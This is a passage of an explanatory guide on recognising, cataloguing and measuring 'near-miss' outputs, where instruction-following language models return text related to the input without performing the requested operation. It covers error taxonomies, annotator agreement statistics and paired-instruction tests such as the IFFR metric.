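# Near-miss outputs in instruction-following models: how to recognise, catalogue and measure them

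## Decide what counts as a near-miss output

People often ask large language models to work on existing text, for example by simplifying a leaflet, translating exam questions or rewording a paragraph. Sometimes the output is clearly related to the source text but isn't what the user asked for. The model may repeat a sentence from the leaflet word for word, or comment on the paragraph instead of rewording it. "Near-miss output" is a convenient label for such results, though not an established one. Researchers use several other names, which often cover different kinds of failure too, so an evaluator needs a definition before counting near-misses.

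### The parts of a prompt

A prompt of this sort has an instruction, which says what to do, and an input text to do it to. The operation is the requested task, such as simplifying or translating. Many instructions also include constraints, which are conditions on the result such as a word limit or a tone.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes almost the same distinction in a taxonomy of model errors, separating the task type and its constraints from an "input context". *Enhancing and Assessing Instruction-Following with Fine-Grained Instruction Variants* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) divides prompts more finely. For example, it splits a request for a polite 20-word text message asking a supervisor for leave into a background fact (the user has to pick up a son) and five sub-instructions. Replacing "polite" with "casual" changes one constraint but leaves the operation, writing the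 message, the same.

Constraints and operations can look alike. One way to tell them apart is to delete the phrase in question and see whether a complete task remains. "Summarise in twenty words" is still a complete task without "in twenty words", so the limit is a constraint. "Translate into French" is incomplete without "into French", so the language is part of the operation, and a Spanish translation fails that operation.

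The model has no such labels. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (Lou, Zhang and Yin, 2024) describes how developers commonly join the instruction and the input text into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Models that take prompts this way tend to overlook negations, warnings and limits on the output that a person would catch.

Models follow instructions largely because of instruction tuning. Before tuning, a model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes such models as completion machines. Developers then train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses. For InstructGPT, an early and influential case, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts for this step, as described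 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model toward the outputs that contractors ranked highest. The tuned models attempted the wrong task less often than GPT-3, the model they started from, but the paper still lists failing to follow instructions among their remaining simple mistakes.

### Two tests

A near-miss output passes a relatedness test but fails an operation test. It passes the relatedness test if it is related to the input text in subject or wording. A practical check is to shuffle a batch of outputs and see whether a person could match this one to its source. It fails the operation test if the model did not carry out the requested operation on that text.

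The operation test needs a minimum standard for each operation, written before anyone looks at the outputs. A simplification must be easier to read and keep the meaning. A paraphrase must keep the meaning in different words. A translation must give the meaning in the target language, and a summary must give the main point in fewer words.

In an invented batch of input texts, one item is "Owing to a mechanical failure aboard the ferry on Monday, the island's sole physician was unable to attend to her patients until Wednesday." The next is "The museum will cease to admit visitors at six o'clock."

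| Operation | Related, operation done (success) | Related, operation not done (near miss) | Unrelated, operation done on the wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplify | The ferry broke down on Monday. So the island's only doctor could not see her patients until Wednesday. | The input sentence, unchanged | The museum stops letting people in at six. |
| Paraphrase | Because the ferry broke down on Monday, it was Wednesday before the island's one doctor could treat her patients. | Owing to a mechanical failure aboard the ferry on Monday, the island's sole physician was unable to leave her patients until Wednesday. | From six o'clock, the museum will let no more visitors in. |
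| Translate into French | En raison d'une panne mécanique à bord du ferry lundi, l'unique médecin de l'île n'a pu s'occuper de ses patients que mercredi. | This sentence explains why patients on an island had to wait for their doctor. | Le musée n'admettra plus de visiteurs à partir de dix-huit heures. |
| Summarise | Ferry failure kept island doctor from patients for two days. | By Thursday the ferry was running again, and the waiting room was full. | Museum entry ends at six. |

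The fourth combination is text that is unrelated to the input and does not perform the task on any input. "Honey keeps for years in a sealed jar" would be an example in every row. An evaluator would see outputs like those in the right-hand column, odd as they look, if a model worked on a neighbouring item or on an example in the prompt.

Most of the near misses in the table would be acceptable replies to a different instruction. The unchanged sentence would be correct if the instruction were "repeat this", and the English remark would be a fair response to a request for a gloss. Identifying near misses therefore requires reading each output together with its instruction.

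### Why they are worth counting

Near misses are easy to overlook because they read well. Someone skimming the results sees a ferry, a physician and the right days of the week, and moves on. Automatic checks can be worse than skimming, because an unchanged copy shares every word with its source and so looks like the most faithful output.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) shows how this can distort a measurement. The study gave 19 models documents from 52 professional fields, requested an edit and then its reverse, and compared the result with the original. After 20 steps, the three strongest models tested (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had degraded about a quarter of the content on average. That figure covers every kind of damage, so it is not a near-miss rate. About 80% of the damage came from occasional rounds that each lowered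 the score by at least ten points, with near-perfect rounds in between, so a spot check can easily miss it. A model could also earn a perfect score by leaving the document untouched in both directions, so the study needed a separate check that models were attempting the edits.

The harm spreads furthest when nobody reads the outputs. If a team uses a model to translate a set of exam questions and the model answers one of them instead, the answer enters the new data set as though it were a question. Data builders evidently expect this failure. The translation prompt in *MDER-DR* (2026) forbids answering the question and then repeats the ban in capital letters, and *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) has an error code that includes solving the text instead of translating it. These precautions don't show how often the failure occurs.

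### Failures to keep separate

Off-topic text fails the relatedness test. Translation research has drawn a similar line: *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) uses "hallucination" only for translations detached from the source text, which excludes a mistranslated name. Relatedness comes in degrees, and the paper also distinguishes full detachment from strong detachment.

A refusal may mention the input text ("I can't translate this sentence about a physician") and so pass the relatedness test. It still needs its own label, because the user can see at once that the model hasn't done the task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a method for analysing failures of AI agents, puts unjustified refusals, ignored instructions and formatting violations into a single class called "instruction unfollowing". That may suit its purpose, but a near-miss rate calculated from such a class would be too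 high by an unknown amount.

Factual errors are also a separate matter, because a near miss may contain nothing false. Huang and colleagues divide hallucinations into those that conflict with the world and those that conflict with what the user supplied, and they put departures from the instruction in the second group. The word "hallucination" by itself therefore does little to separate near misses from factual errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus definition of the term and reports that most papers on the subject measure a single error rate without distinguishing between types.

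Of these, broken constraints are the easiest to confuse with near misses. Suppose the user wants the ferry sentence simplified in at most fifteen words. The simplification in the table has eighteen, so the model performed the right operation but exceeded the limit. Xu and colleagues distinguish the two as "task type inconsistency" and "task requirement inconsistency". Their example of a wrong task type is a model that is asked to add up a list of numbers and removes the duplicates instead. Under their annotation criteria, an output counts as breaking a requirement only if it is right in every other respect. Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 2022, with separate yes-or-no labels for attempting the wrong task, satisfying a stated constraint and hallucinating.

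The distinction can be hard to apply. Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to detect their categories, but only about half of its detections of a wrong task type were correct.

Success at the task is also weak evidence that a model followed the instructions, and vice versa. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, 30.6% of failed attempts on the instruction-following tasks passed every check on the task itself but broke an instruction about how to behave. This is the reverse of a near miss. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite case, in which a user asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and the model returns the placeholder word "title" inside them. A script that looks for the brackets passes this output even though it contains no blog title.

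Constraints can even cause the operation to fail. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) score the core task separately from the constraints in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took problems that each model had solved, added constraints that the model's own correct answer already met, and ran the problems again. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, still solved 91.4% on average across mathematics, question answering and code; several models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved between 65% and 82%. These were not rewriting tasks, so the size of the effect may differ for rewriting. The result is still a good reason to keep side constraints out of a prompt meant to test the operation.

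### The other use of "near miss"

Several papers from 2026 use "near miss" for an output that fails only one or a few of many requirements. *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to failures that miss no more than three criteria, on a benchmark that averages 16.6 criteria per task and gives credit only when an output meets all of them. Near misses made up 48.3% of the tasks that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, failed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) is stricter. It counts 281 tasks that failed on exactly one item, and 99% of them passed when the researchers deleted that item and reran the task. In coding, *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) applies the term to a set of failed runs in which the median run passed 86% of its target tests.

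*DiscoverLLM* (2026) uses "near-miss" more loosely, for a related variant of an unmet requirement, with "Includes a dog" and "Includes a wolf" among its examples.

These studies all measure how far an output falls short of full marks, so a good summary that is two words too long counts as a near miss. It doesn't under the definition used here, but a copied sentence can, even if it meets every length and format rule in the prompt. Near-miss rates from those studies therefore can't be compared with rates based on this definition.

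### Borderline cases

If the model simplifies the ferry sentence only by changing "physician" to "doctor", the output is still a simplification, though a poor one, because it gives a little help to a reader who struggled with the original. Calling it a near miss would confuse how good the output is with what kind of output it is. But a model that swapped just one word in every sentence would then have a near-miss rate of zero. Adding a third label, "partly done", and counting it separately handles this better than broadening either of the other two labels.

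A paraphrase that changes one word can fail by staying too close to the original or by changing its meaning. Replacing "sole" with "only" keeps the meaning but barely changes the wording. This is another "partly done", or a near miss if the written standard requires a new sentence structure. Replacing "attend to" with "leave", as in the table, makes the sentence describe a different event. The number of changed words doesn't reliably show which failure has occurred. Laban and colleagues point out that changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins a recipe, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect.

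Translation needs a slightly different rule from paraphrase. A French translation that says Tuesday instead of Monday is still a translation, though it contains a mistake, because the change of language shows that the model translated the text. A paraphrase with the same error is a new statement, since a rewording only counts as a paraphrase if it keeps the meaning. This distinction is a convention, and an evaluator could reasonably count both outputs as near misses, provided they set the rule before scoring starts.

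Some instructions have two fair readings. "Break this sentence down" could mean splitting it into shorter sentences or analysing its grammar, and a model that does either has done what the user asked. The evaluator should accept both or rewrite the instruction. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, but acknowledged that a contractor's reading could differ from the user's intention. Before testing, Yang and colleagues discarded prompts without enough background, such as requests to summarise a missing passage, and kept 1,773 of 2,000. Evaluators should discard prompts with missing input text in any case, because without it there is nothing to compare the output with in the relatedness test.

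Recent benchmarks have started to write such decisions down. *EverydayBench* (2026) has rules for close calls that classify a fault by what is missing rather than by how much, and it allows "other" only as a last resort. For each task, *CoworkerBench* (2026) lists kinds of work that come close but must not pass. A grader who wants to write that the work "comes close to" one of them has to decide whether it matches before giving a verdict. Clear definitions don't remove every dispute, though. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o produce errors for each of their categories, and two annotators independently checked every item against written criteria. They agreed on about 81% of the items, and only two-thirds of the raw items met the criteria.

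## Sort failed outputs into types

Two models can have the same near-miss rate but fail in different ways. One may return a third of its sentences unchanged, while the other answers questions it should translate. An error catalogue, a list of failure types with a count for each, shows the difference. Research teams have published several, and their categories overlap enough to supply a working list. Their percentages are harder to reuse because the models, tasks and counting rules differ.

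### Build the catalogue

The catalogue should start from a random sample of all the outputs, including those that an automatic metric scored well. Unchanged copies can score well on such metrics, so reading only the low scorers could miss them. The sample also has to be large enough to include rarer types. A type that makes up 2% of outputs has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 150, and more than a 50% chance with a sample of 30.

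Logs from a live product need extra care, because many requests come from the same template. For *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) drew a benchmark from the internal traffic of the company T-Tech. They grouped near-identical prompts into templates and sampled each template in proportion to the square root of its frequency. A template with 10,000 requests then supplies ten times as many items as one with 100, rather than a hundred times as many. Percentages from such a sample therefore no longer match the traffic.

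The next step is to write a short description of what went wrong in each failed output, and only then merge similar descriptions into codes. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that handle images as well as text, followed this order. It excluded runs that failed because of the simulator or another technical fault, and gave each remaining failure one label based on the earliest mistake that mattered. Merging the descriptions produced six main categories.

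The coder chooses how far to merge categories. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes errors from the categories researchers group them into, which depend on how finely the researchers divide them. If a batch contains 30 copies and 25 answers to questions that the model should have translated, copying is the most common failure. But if the coder splits the copies into 18 exact ones and 12 with a small change, answering becomes the most common, although the outputs are the same. Two models are therefore comparable only if the coder uses the same set of codes for both.

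The codes should also all describe the same kind of thing. In a separate error analysis by Tsymboi and colleagues, three annotators gave each of 2,500 responses one primary failure. The largest category, "classification" (36.0%), names a task the model got wrong. Other categories, such as formatting (21.0%) and other instruction violations (16.9%), name the kind of rule it broke. If a model discusses a customer's complaint instead of classifying it, a coder could defend either kind of label.

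Two people should then code the same outputs without seeing each other's labels. The share of items on which they agree can look impressive simply because one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Suppose two coders sort 100 near misses into copies and everything else. Each finds 70 copies, and they agree on 80 items. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. The T-Tech annotators reached a kappa of 0.62 on their six categories and settled each label by majority vote.

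When kappa is low, the coders can list the pairs of codes they confused, rewrite the definitions of those codes and code a fresh batch, because agreement on the old batch would partly reflect their discussion of it.

Counting comes last, and the percentages need a stated denominator. *InteractiveWorld* reports percentages of the failures attributable to the model, not of all runs. If one output in ten fails, a type that accounts for 30% of failures affects 3% of outputs.

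### The Turking Test

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) contains an early and unusually detailed catalogue of failed outputs. Its error types are still useful, but its error rates don't show how often a current assistant fails, because the model tested was GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

The name refers to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs. GPT-2 took the place of workers who write items for three language datasets:

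- For SNLI, the worker reads a photo caption and writes three more, one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true and one definitely false.
- For SQuAD, the worker writes questions that a phrase from a given Wikipedia paragraph can answer.
- For NewsQA, the worker writes questions about the highlights of a news story.

Efrat and Levy also gave GPT-2 two simpler kinds of task. In one, it had to list the nouns in a sentence, sometimes only those that met a condition. In the other, it had to write the nth word or character.

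The scoring was lenient. Ten college graduates judged the outputs, and under the "prefix rule" they accepted any output that began with a valid answer, whatever came after it. The "introduction rule" allowed an opening such as "Here are the nouns of the sentence:". SNLI captions could come in any order, and SQuAD required only three questions, without answers, although the original instructions encouraged five questions with answers. The researchers also adjusted the wording of the instructions to suit the model and reported the better score from two generation methods. Even so, of 500 outputs per dataset task, only 0.4% were valid for SNLI, 0.2% for SQuAD and 4.2% for NewsQA.

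Efrat and Levy added a looser measure, "form consistency", to check whether GPT-2 was at least producing the right kind of output. An output is form consistent if it would be correct for some other possible input. For example, when given a caption about five children playing a video game, GPT-2 wrote three captions about men walking or sitting, which would have been a valid set for a caption about a man in a hat out walking. A good simplification of the wrong sentence is the same kind of failure. In samples of 50 outputs, 12% were form consistent for SNLI, 6% for SQuAD and 22% for NewsQA.

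The researchers then looked for recurring errors in 150 outputs per task. A dash in the table means that they give no figure.

| Error pattern | SNLI | SQuAD | NewsQA | Closest label under the definition used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the input text | 17% | 3% | 24% | Near miss |
| Continues the instructions | 19% | – | – | Near miss if it is still related to the input text |
| Asks only questions that are unrelated or would fit any text | – | 38% | 9% | Usually off-topic |
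| Draws on the worked example in the prompt | 11% | – | 6% | Operation done on the wrong text, or copied prompt |
| Breaks a stated ban | – | – | 49% | Broken constraint |

Continuing the input was more common when the input was short. For example, when given three highlights about an anatomy app, GPT-2 wrote more statements about such apps instead of questions.

The largest figure in the table, 49%, mostly reflects a different problem, which is that about half the outputs contained at least one question of a kind the NewsQA instructions banned ("why" questions and some "how" questions). An output can break that ban and still consist of questions about the story. The percentages can't be added up because the patterns overlap. For example, the paper presents one SNLI output both as a continuation of the instructions and as a case of borrowing from the example.

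In the simpler tasks, GPT-2 copied the sentence or the whole instruction in 10% of the plain noun lists, 30% of the noun lists with a condition, 46% of the nth-word outputs and 59% of the nth-character outputs. Its accuracy on the last two tasks was 2.0% and 1.3%, lower than the 6.4% from always writing "the" and the 13.8% from always writing "e".

Some of this copying may have little to do with the instructions. The figures come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and is prone to loops. Sampling tends to reduce repetition, but when Efrat and Levy tried it, they got no correct noun lists. Small changes in wording may also have mattered. In 50 repetitive outputs from each task, 96% of the nth-character outputs began with the input sentence, compared with none of the nth-word outputs.

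Efrat and Levy report 98% agreement between annotators on whether an output was valid, but only 1.6% of the outputs were valid. If that rate also held for the outputs that two people scored, chance alone would produce about 97% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.4. This is why kappa is worth calculating. The paper gives no agreement figure for the error patterns.

### Errors in revising and editing

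Later catalogues cover instruction-tuned models. In *KIWI*, Xu, Lo and colleagues (2024) asked people with experience in language-processing research to improve long answers to research questions with the help of GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama 2. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues whose taxonomy separates task types from requirements.) The participants requested one change at a time, rated each revision and explained the rating in a comment. They rated 760 of the 1,260 revisions "neutral" or "bad". GPT-4 did best, with 59% of its revisions rated "good".

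The KIWI team sorted 30 of these failures by hand into five categories, and GPT-4 then applied the categories to all 760. It labelled 31% "unrequested change", 21% "ignored", 11% "constraint failure", 9% "poor integration" and 28% "others".

Of these, "ignored" is the closest to a near miss. In the paper's example, a participant asked for less discussion of one topic, but the model cut nothing. The 21% amounts to about 160 revisions, or 13% of all 1,260. An "unrequested change" is often the opposite problem, because the model may make the requested edit but also alter text it should have left alone. One model shortened the right paragraphs but added another and dropped earlier information.

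These shares are rough estimates. GPT-4's labels matched human ones on 90% of 22 test items, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 97%. GPT-4 also based its labels on the instruction and the participant's comment, not the revision, so each label depends on which fault the participant chose to mention. The ratings of revisions as good or not good, made before the sorting, were also noisy. A second person rated 65 of the revisions and agreed with the original rating 80% of the time.

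The categories also don't identify causes. When a request needed new information, the system first searched a set of papers for relevant passages. In 6 of 20 sampled failures on such requests, the search had found nothing relevant. The comment would describe the same missing information whether the search or the model was at fault.

Smaller edits fail in more specific ways. *The SIFo Benchmark* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) gave models a short Wikipedia passage with three to six instructions to insert, replace or delete words, each applying to the result of the previous one. GPT-4 completed the full sequence in 42.5% of cases, and Llama 3 70B, the best of the open models, in 18%.

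The paper gives examples of the errors but doesn't report what share each type makes up. Llama 3 was first told to delete "the", but it also deleted "film", which it was supposed to replace in the next step. It also inserted "Walt" before "Reading" instead of after it. In a separate task about access rules, the model was told to change a password to "cosmos2024" but instead put "cosmos" in a list of exhibition topics. Chen and colleagues suggest that the deletion error comes from mixing up instructions and the other two from associations learned in pre-training, but they don't test either explanation.

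### A working list of types

The list below has five types. The outputs in it are invented, and all respond to the ferry sentence used earlier, which appears in full in the first row.

| Type | How to recognise it | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or near-copy | The input text comes back with no change that advances the operation. | Simplify | Here is a simpler version: Owing to a mechanical failure aboard the ferry on Monday, the island's sole physician was unable to attend to her patients until Wednesday. |
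| Continuation | The output is what might come next if the input text were part of something longer. | Translate into French | She saw the last of them a little after nine that evening. |
| Task substitution | The model answers, comments, advises or does some other recognisable task. | Paraphrase | The island should recruit a second physician so that this does not happen again. |
| Wrong direction or wrong part | The model does the right kind of work but reverses it or applies it in the wrong place. | Simplify | Consequent upon a mechanical malfunction aboard the ferry on Monday, the island's solitary medical practitioner was precluded from attending to her patients until Wednesday. |
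| Damage to meaning | The operation is visible, but the output makes a different statement. | Simplify | The ferry broke down on Monday. The island's only doctor was ill until Wednesday. |

Strictly speaking, copying and continuing are also substitutions, since "repeat this" and "carry on from here" are tasks. They should have their own rows because a coder can recognise them without guessing which task the model did instead. Occasionally a copy is the right answer, as when one KIWI participant told the model to copy the text unchanged.

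Under the convention suggested earlier, a simplification or paraphrase that damages the meaning is a near miss, but a translation with a wrong detail is only a mistake. Refusals, off-topic text, broken constraints and "partly done" outputs stay off the list and keep their own labels.

A fourth published scheme helps to test the list because it covers a rewriting task. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) includes a catalogue of failures in detoxification, which means rewriting an offensive sentence to make it inoffensive while keeping its meaning. A human annotator sorted these failures. The next table matches the schemes to the five types, though some of the matches are loose. For instance, a sentence that is "not detoxified" may have changed in other ways.

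| Type | Turking Test | KIWI | SIFo | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or near-copy | Repeats the sentence or instruction | Ignored | – | Sentence not detoxified |
| Continuation | Continues the input text | – | – | – |
| Task substitution | – | – | – | Reply instead of detoxification |
| Wrong direction or wrong part | – | Some unrequested changes | Word in the wrong place, wrong word deleted, wrong item changed | – |
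| Damage to meaning | – | – | – | Changed meaning, part of the sentence left out |

The schemes agree most on the first row. Only the Turking Test has a category for continuation, which makes sense for a model that had learned only to continue text. Keeping the code for newer models takes little effort, and a count of zero would be informative. The detoxification annotator also had categories for extra comments, refusals, and replies in English where Russian was required. Each of these can occur alongside a type from the list.

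Many outputs fit two types. In one SNLI case, GPT-2 had to write three new captions for a photo of a woman with a pink phone. It returned the original caption followed by two captions from the worked example in the prompt, so it both copied the input text and answered the wrong item. When Llama 3 deleted "film" along with "the", it edited the wrong part and changed the sentence's meaning.

One solution is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each fault. Ouyang and colleagues asked eleven such questions for InstructGPT, so one output could be marked as both attempting the wrong task and hallucinating. However, a "yes" doesn't record what the model did instead. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and those in a separate group about 77%, but the paper doesn't report agreement on the wrong-task question.

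Coders can answer yes or no for every type, then use a fixed rule to choose one primary label for the count. The simplest rule is to take the first type in the table that applies, so a copied sentence with a new one added is labelled a copy. The rule used for *InteractiveWorld*, which picks the earliest important mistake, suits a run with many steps better than a rewritten sentence.

### Have a language model draft the catalogue

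If a test has known wrong answers, a script can assign some types by matching outputs against them. For free rewriting tasks, someone has to read the outputs to sort them, though a language model can do a first pass.

Chirkova and colleagues' method has two steps. First, the model receives the user's request, a correct answer and the failed output, and explains the most important problem. Then it goes through these explanations one at a time, either adding one to the count of an existing type or creating a new type with a short name and description. It never revisits an earlier decision, so the order of the outputs may affect the types.

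To test the first step, the researchers described 297 failures from 12 datasets themselves. GPT-4o's explanations matched theirs in 66% of cases, and those of the much smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B matched in 31%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the explanations matched. In a check of 50 cases, strong commercial models, including Claude, agreed with a person's judgment 85–90% of the time. GPT-4o's match rate was 78% for detoxification, 66% for English–Russian translation and 56% for general instruction following. In one detoxification failure, a model replied to the offensive sentence, and GPT-4o correctly explained that it had admonished the user instead of rewriting the text. However, the annotators skipped outputs with more than one problem, so an ordinary batch is likely to be harder.

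The second step is weaker. The researchers compared the model's groups with a person's using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data built from known types but only 0.14 on the real failures. Its draft types are therefore useful as suggestions, but its counts can't replace human coding. It is safer to have people write the codes and the model apply them, as the KIWI team did, with a much larger check than 22 items.

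Using a model to decide which outputs have failed, as well as to sort them, adds another source of error. In the KIWI study, GPT-4 agreed with participants' ratings of good or not good 68% of the time at best, while a second person agreed 80% of the time.

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, applied a similar method on a much larger scale. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, analysed about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and sorted them into 17 types. "Missing Required Element" (leaving out something the task calls for) was the second most common type, and "Specification Misinterpretation" was the fifth. "Specification Misinterpretation" is the closest to a near miss, but it covers both misunderstood tasks and wrongly formatted parameters, so its share can't be used as a near-miss rate.

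About 95% of the failures fitted one of the 17 types. The reported accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because a second language model only had to choose whether the assigned type or another picked at random fitted better. Guessing would score 50% on this test, which is far easier than choosing among all 17 types. The method also starts from outputs that a benchmark has already marked wrong, so it misses any copy that the benchmark accepted.

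The data come mostly from questions, coding and tool use, and some of the models are older, such as Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The T-Tech analysis from September 2026 covers live requests, but none of its six categories is specifically for doing the wrong task. *InteractiveWorld*, from October, sorts mistakes in perception, memory and planning. None of these three catalogues includes counts of near misses in rewriting by a current model.

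## Build tests that change the instruction and keep the input

A catalogue covers only the failures that turn up in a batch. To find more, an evaluator can run the same input under two instructions that call for different outputs. If the model uses the instruction, its output should change in a predictable way. If the output stays the same, at least one result is a failure, however good it looks by itself.

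### Choose instructions that need different outputs

Suppose we give three models the ferry sentence twice each, once asking them to simplify it and once asking them to make it more formal. The outputs below are invented.

| Model | "Simplify this sentence" | "Make this sentence more formal" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The ferry broke down on Monday. So the island's only doctor could not see her patients until Wednesday. | As a consequence of a mechanical failure aboard the ferry on Monday, the island's sole physician was prevented from attending to her patients until Wednesday. | The operation changed with the instruction. |
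| B | The ferry broke down on Monday. So the island's only doctor could not see her patients until Wednesday. | The same two sentences | The model simplified both times. |
| C | Due to a mechanical fault on the ferry on Monday, the island's only physician was unable to attend to her patients until Wednesday. | The same sentence | The model lightly reworded the sentence both times. |

Models A and B would get the same mark if the test used only "simplify". Model C is harder to catch because a lenient grader might accept its sentence as a weak attempt at either task. An output that fits both instructions isn't evidence that the model used the one it was given.

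Some inputs can produce the same acceptable output under both instructions, so they can't show which one the model followed. For example, "The shop is shut" leaves nothing to simplify, and doubling zero gives zero. Before the test, the evaluator should write down the acceptable outputs for each instruction and drop any item where the two sets overlap.

A changed output doesn't prove compliance either, because models also react to incidental wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) measures this with variants of the prompts in IFEval, a widely used benchmark of requirements that a script can check, such as a length or a keyword. The best open model scored 92.1% on the original prompts but 71.0% on a stricter score covering ten variants of each. The weakest fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. A sensible control is to test each instruction in several wordings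 that mean the same thing. The model should perform the same operation for all of them and change it only when the instruction specifies a different one.

Neighbouring instructions of this kind are also useful for testing LLM judges.

### Measure the default task

A pair is most informative when one of its instructions goes against the model's default task, meaning what the model would have done anyway. An evaluator can measure this default instead of guessing it.

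The method is to withhold the instruction and see what the model does without it. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, which edit files and run commands over many steps. (This is not the Huang team that surveyed hallucination.) The researchers ran coding tasks without the rule in question on nine model versions. If at least five behaved alike, they treated that behaviour as the default and labelled the rule as matching it, opposing it or neutral. This produced labels for 287 of the 642 rules in their library. The other labels come from the researchers' earlier judgments or from sources they could not trace.

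A majority default may be wrong for a particular model, though. *ReFormBench* (2026) avoids this by basing the formatting changes it requests on each model's own unconstrained answer to the question. If one model normally answers in bullet points and another in paragraphs, "use paragraphs" tests only the first.

The same approach would work for rewriting. An evaluator could submit 100 paragraphs with no instruction and count how often the model summarises, comments on or corrects the text, or asks what the user wants. If it summarises 70 of them, a good score on "summarise this" is weak evidence that it follows instructions. The counts measure one model's tendency on one kind of input, and don't show what causes it.

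### Wrong options, opposite labels and doubled answers

The clearest use of same-input pairs is a July 2026 study by Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models, from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each item came with a standard instruction and a non-standard one:

- For multiple-choice questions, the model had to pick the correct option or an incorrect one.
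- For sentiment classification, it had to say whether a text was positive or negative, or give the opposite label.
- For arithmetic word problems, it had to give the answer or twice the answer.

The researchers worded each instruction in three ways. For example, one of the non-standard arithmetic prompts defined x as the correct answer and told the model to return 2*x instead of x. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same.

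The researchers used deterministic decoding and switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. For multiple choice, they compared the scores the model gave A, B, C and D as the first token of its answer and took the highest. They did the same with "positive" and "negative" for sentiment. For arithmetic, they let the model write a full response and used a script to extract the last number.

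Their main metric is the instruction-following failure rate (IFFR). Let y be the correct answer to the original question, ŷ_s the model's answer under the standard instruction and ŷ_ns its answer under the non-standard one. Then:

IFFR = P(ŷ_ns = y | ŷ_s = y) = (items answered with y under both instructions) / (items answered with y under the standard instruction)

A rate of 100% means that the model always gave the usual answer to questions it could solve, despite the instruction to give a different one. The table shows the mean IFFR over the three wordings, in percent.

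| Data set (items) | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle, reading comprehension (1,436) | 95.72 | 97.97 | 80.74 | 25.09 | 4.15 |
| ARC-Challenge, school science (1,165) | 79.75 | 92.06 | 36.06 | 20.06 | 0.53 |
| OpenBookQA, school science (500) | 70.63 | 83.64 | 30.80 | 15.73 | 1.38 |
| Multi-class Sentiment, informal texts (3,276) | 95.71 | 89.80 | 29.45 | 20.04 | 2.74 |
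| Rotten Tomatoes, film reviews (1,066) | 93.57 | 84.14 | 36.83 | 49.92 | 8.63 |
| FinancialPhraseBank, financial news (197) | 97.67 | 94.06 | 32.54 | 57.29 | 2.38 |
| MAWPS, arithmetic (355) | 60.83 | 24.21 | 25.23 | 4.19 | 5.61 |
| Calc-asdiv-a, arithmetic (1,218) | 60.14 | 24.18 | 29.73 | 6.31 | 1.41 |
| MultiArith, arithmetic (180) | 60.69 | 21.51 | 19.91 | 5.19 | 17.73 |

The Multi-class Sentiment row gives the best evidence that solving a task and following an instruction are different abilities. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy under the standard instruction rose only from 88.08% to 90.24%, while IFFR fell from 95.71% to 2.74%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the fall in IFFR.

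The improvement with size isn't smooth. The 2B model did worse than the 0.8B model on all three multiple-choice sets, and the 9B model did worse than the 4B model on two of the three sentiment sets. On MultiArith, the largest model solved 97.04% of the problems under the standard instruction, but its rate of failing to double the answer was more than three times that of the 9B model.

Farajidizaji and Raina read the MultiArith result as a return to the familiar arithmetic task, but they don't test that explanation. There were only 180 problems, so the two rates correspond to about 31 undoubled answers for the 27B model and 7 for the 9B model. The 27B model's rate also varied a lot with the wording (standard deviation 8.77 points) and was low on the other two arithmetic sets. These results don't yet show that scale makes this failure worse.

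Wording mattered even more for the middle-sized models. The 9B model averaged 57.29% on FinancialPhraseBank across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46 points. That mean and spread are possible only if one rate is below 10% and another is above 80%, so the model usually followed one wording and rarely followed another. The mean doesn't show this difference, so evaluators should publish the rate for each wording next to it.

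### What IFFR leaves out

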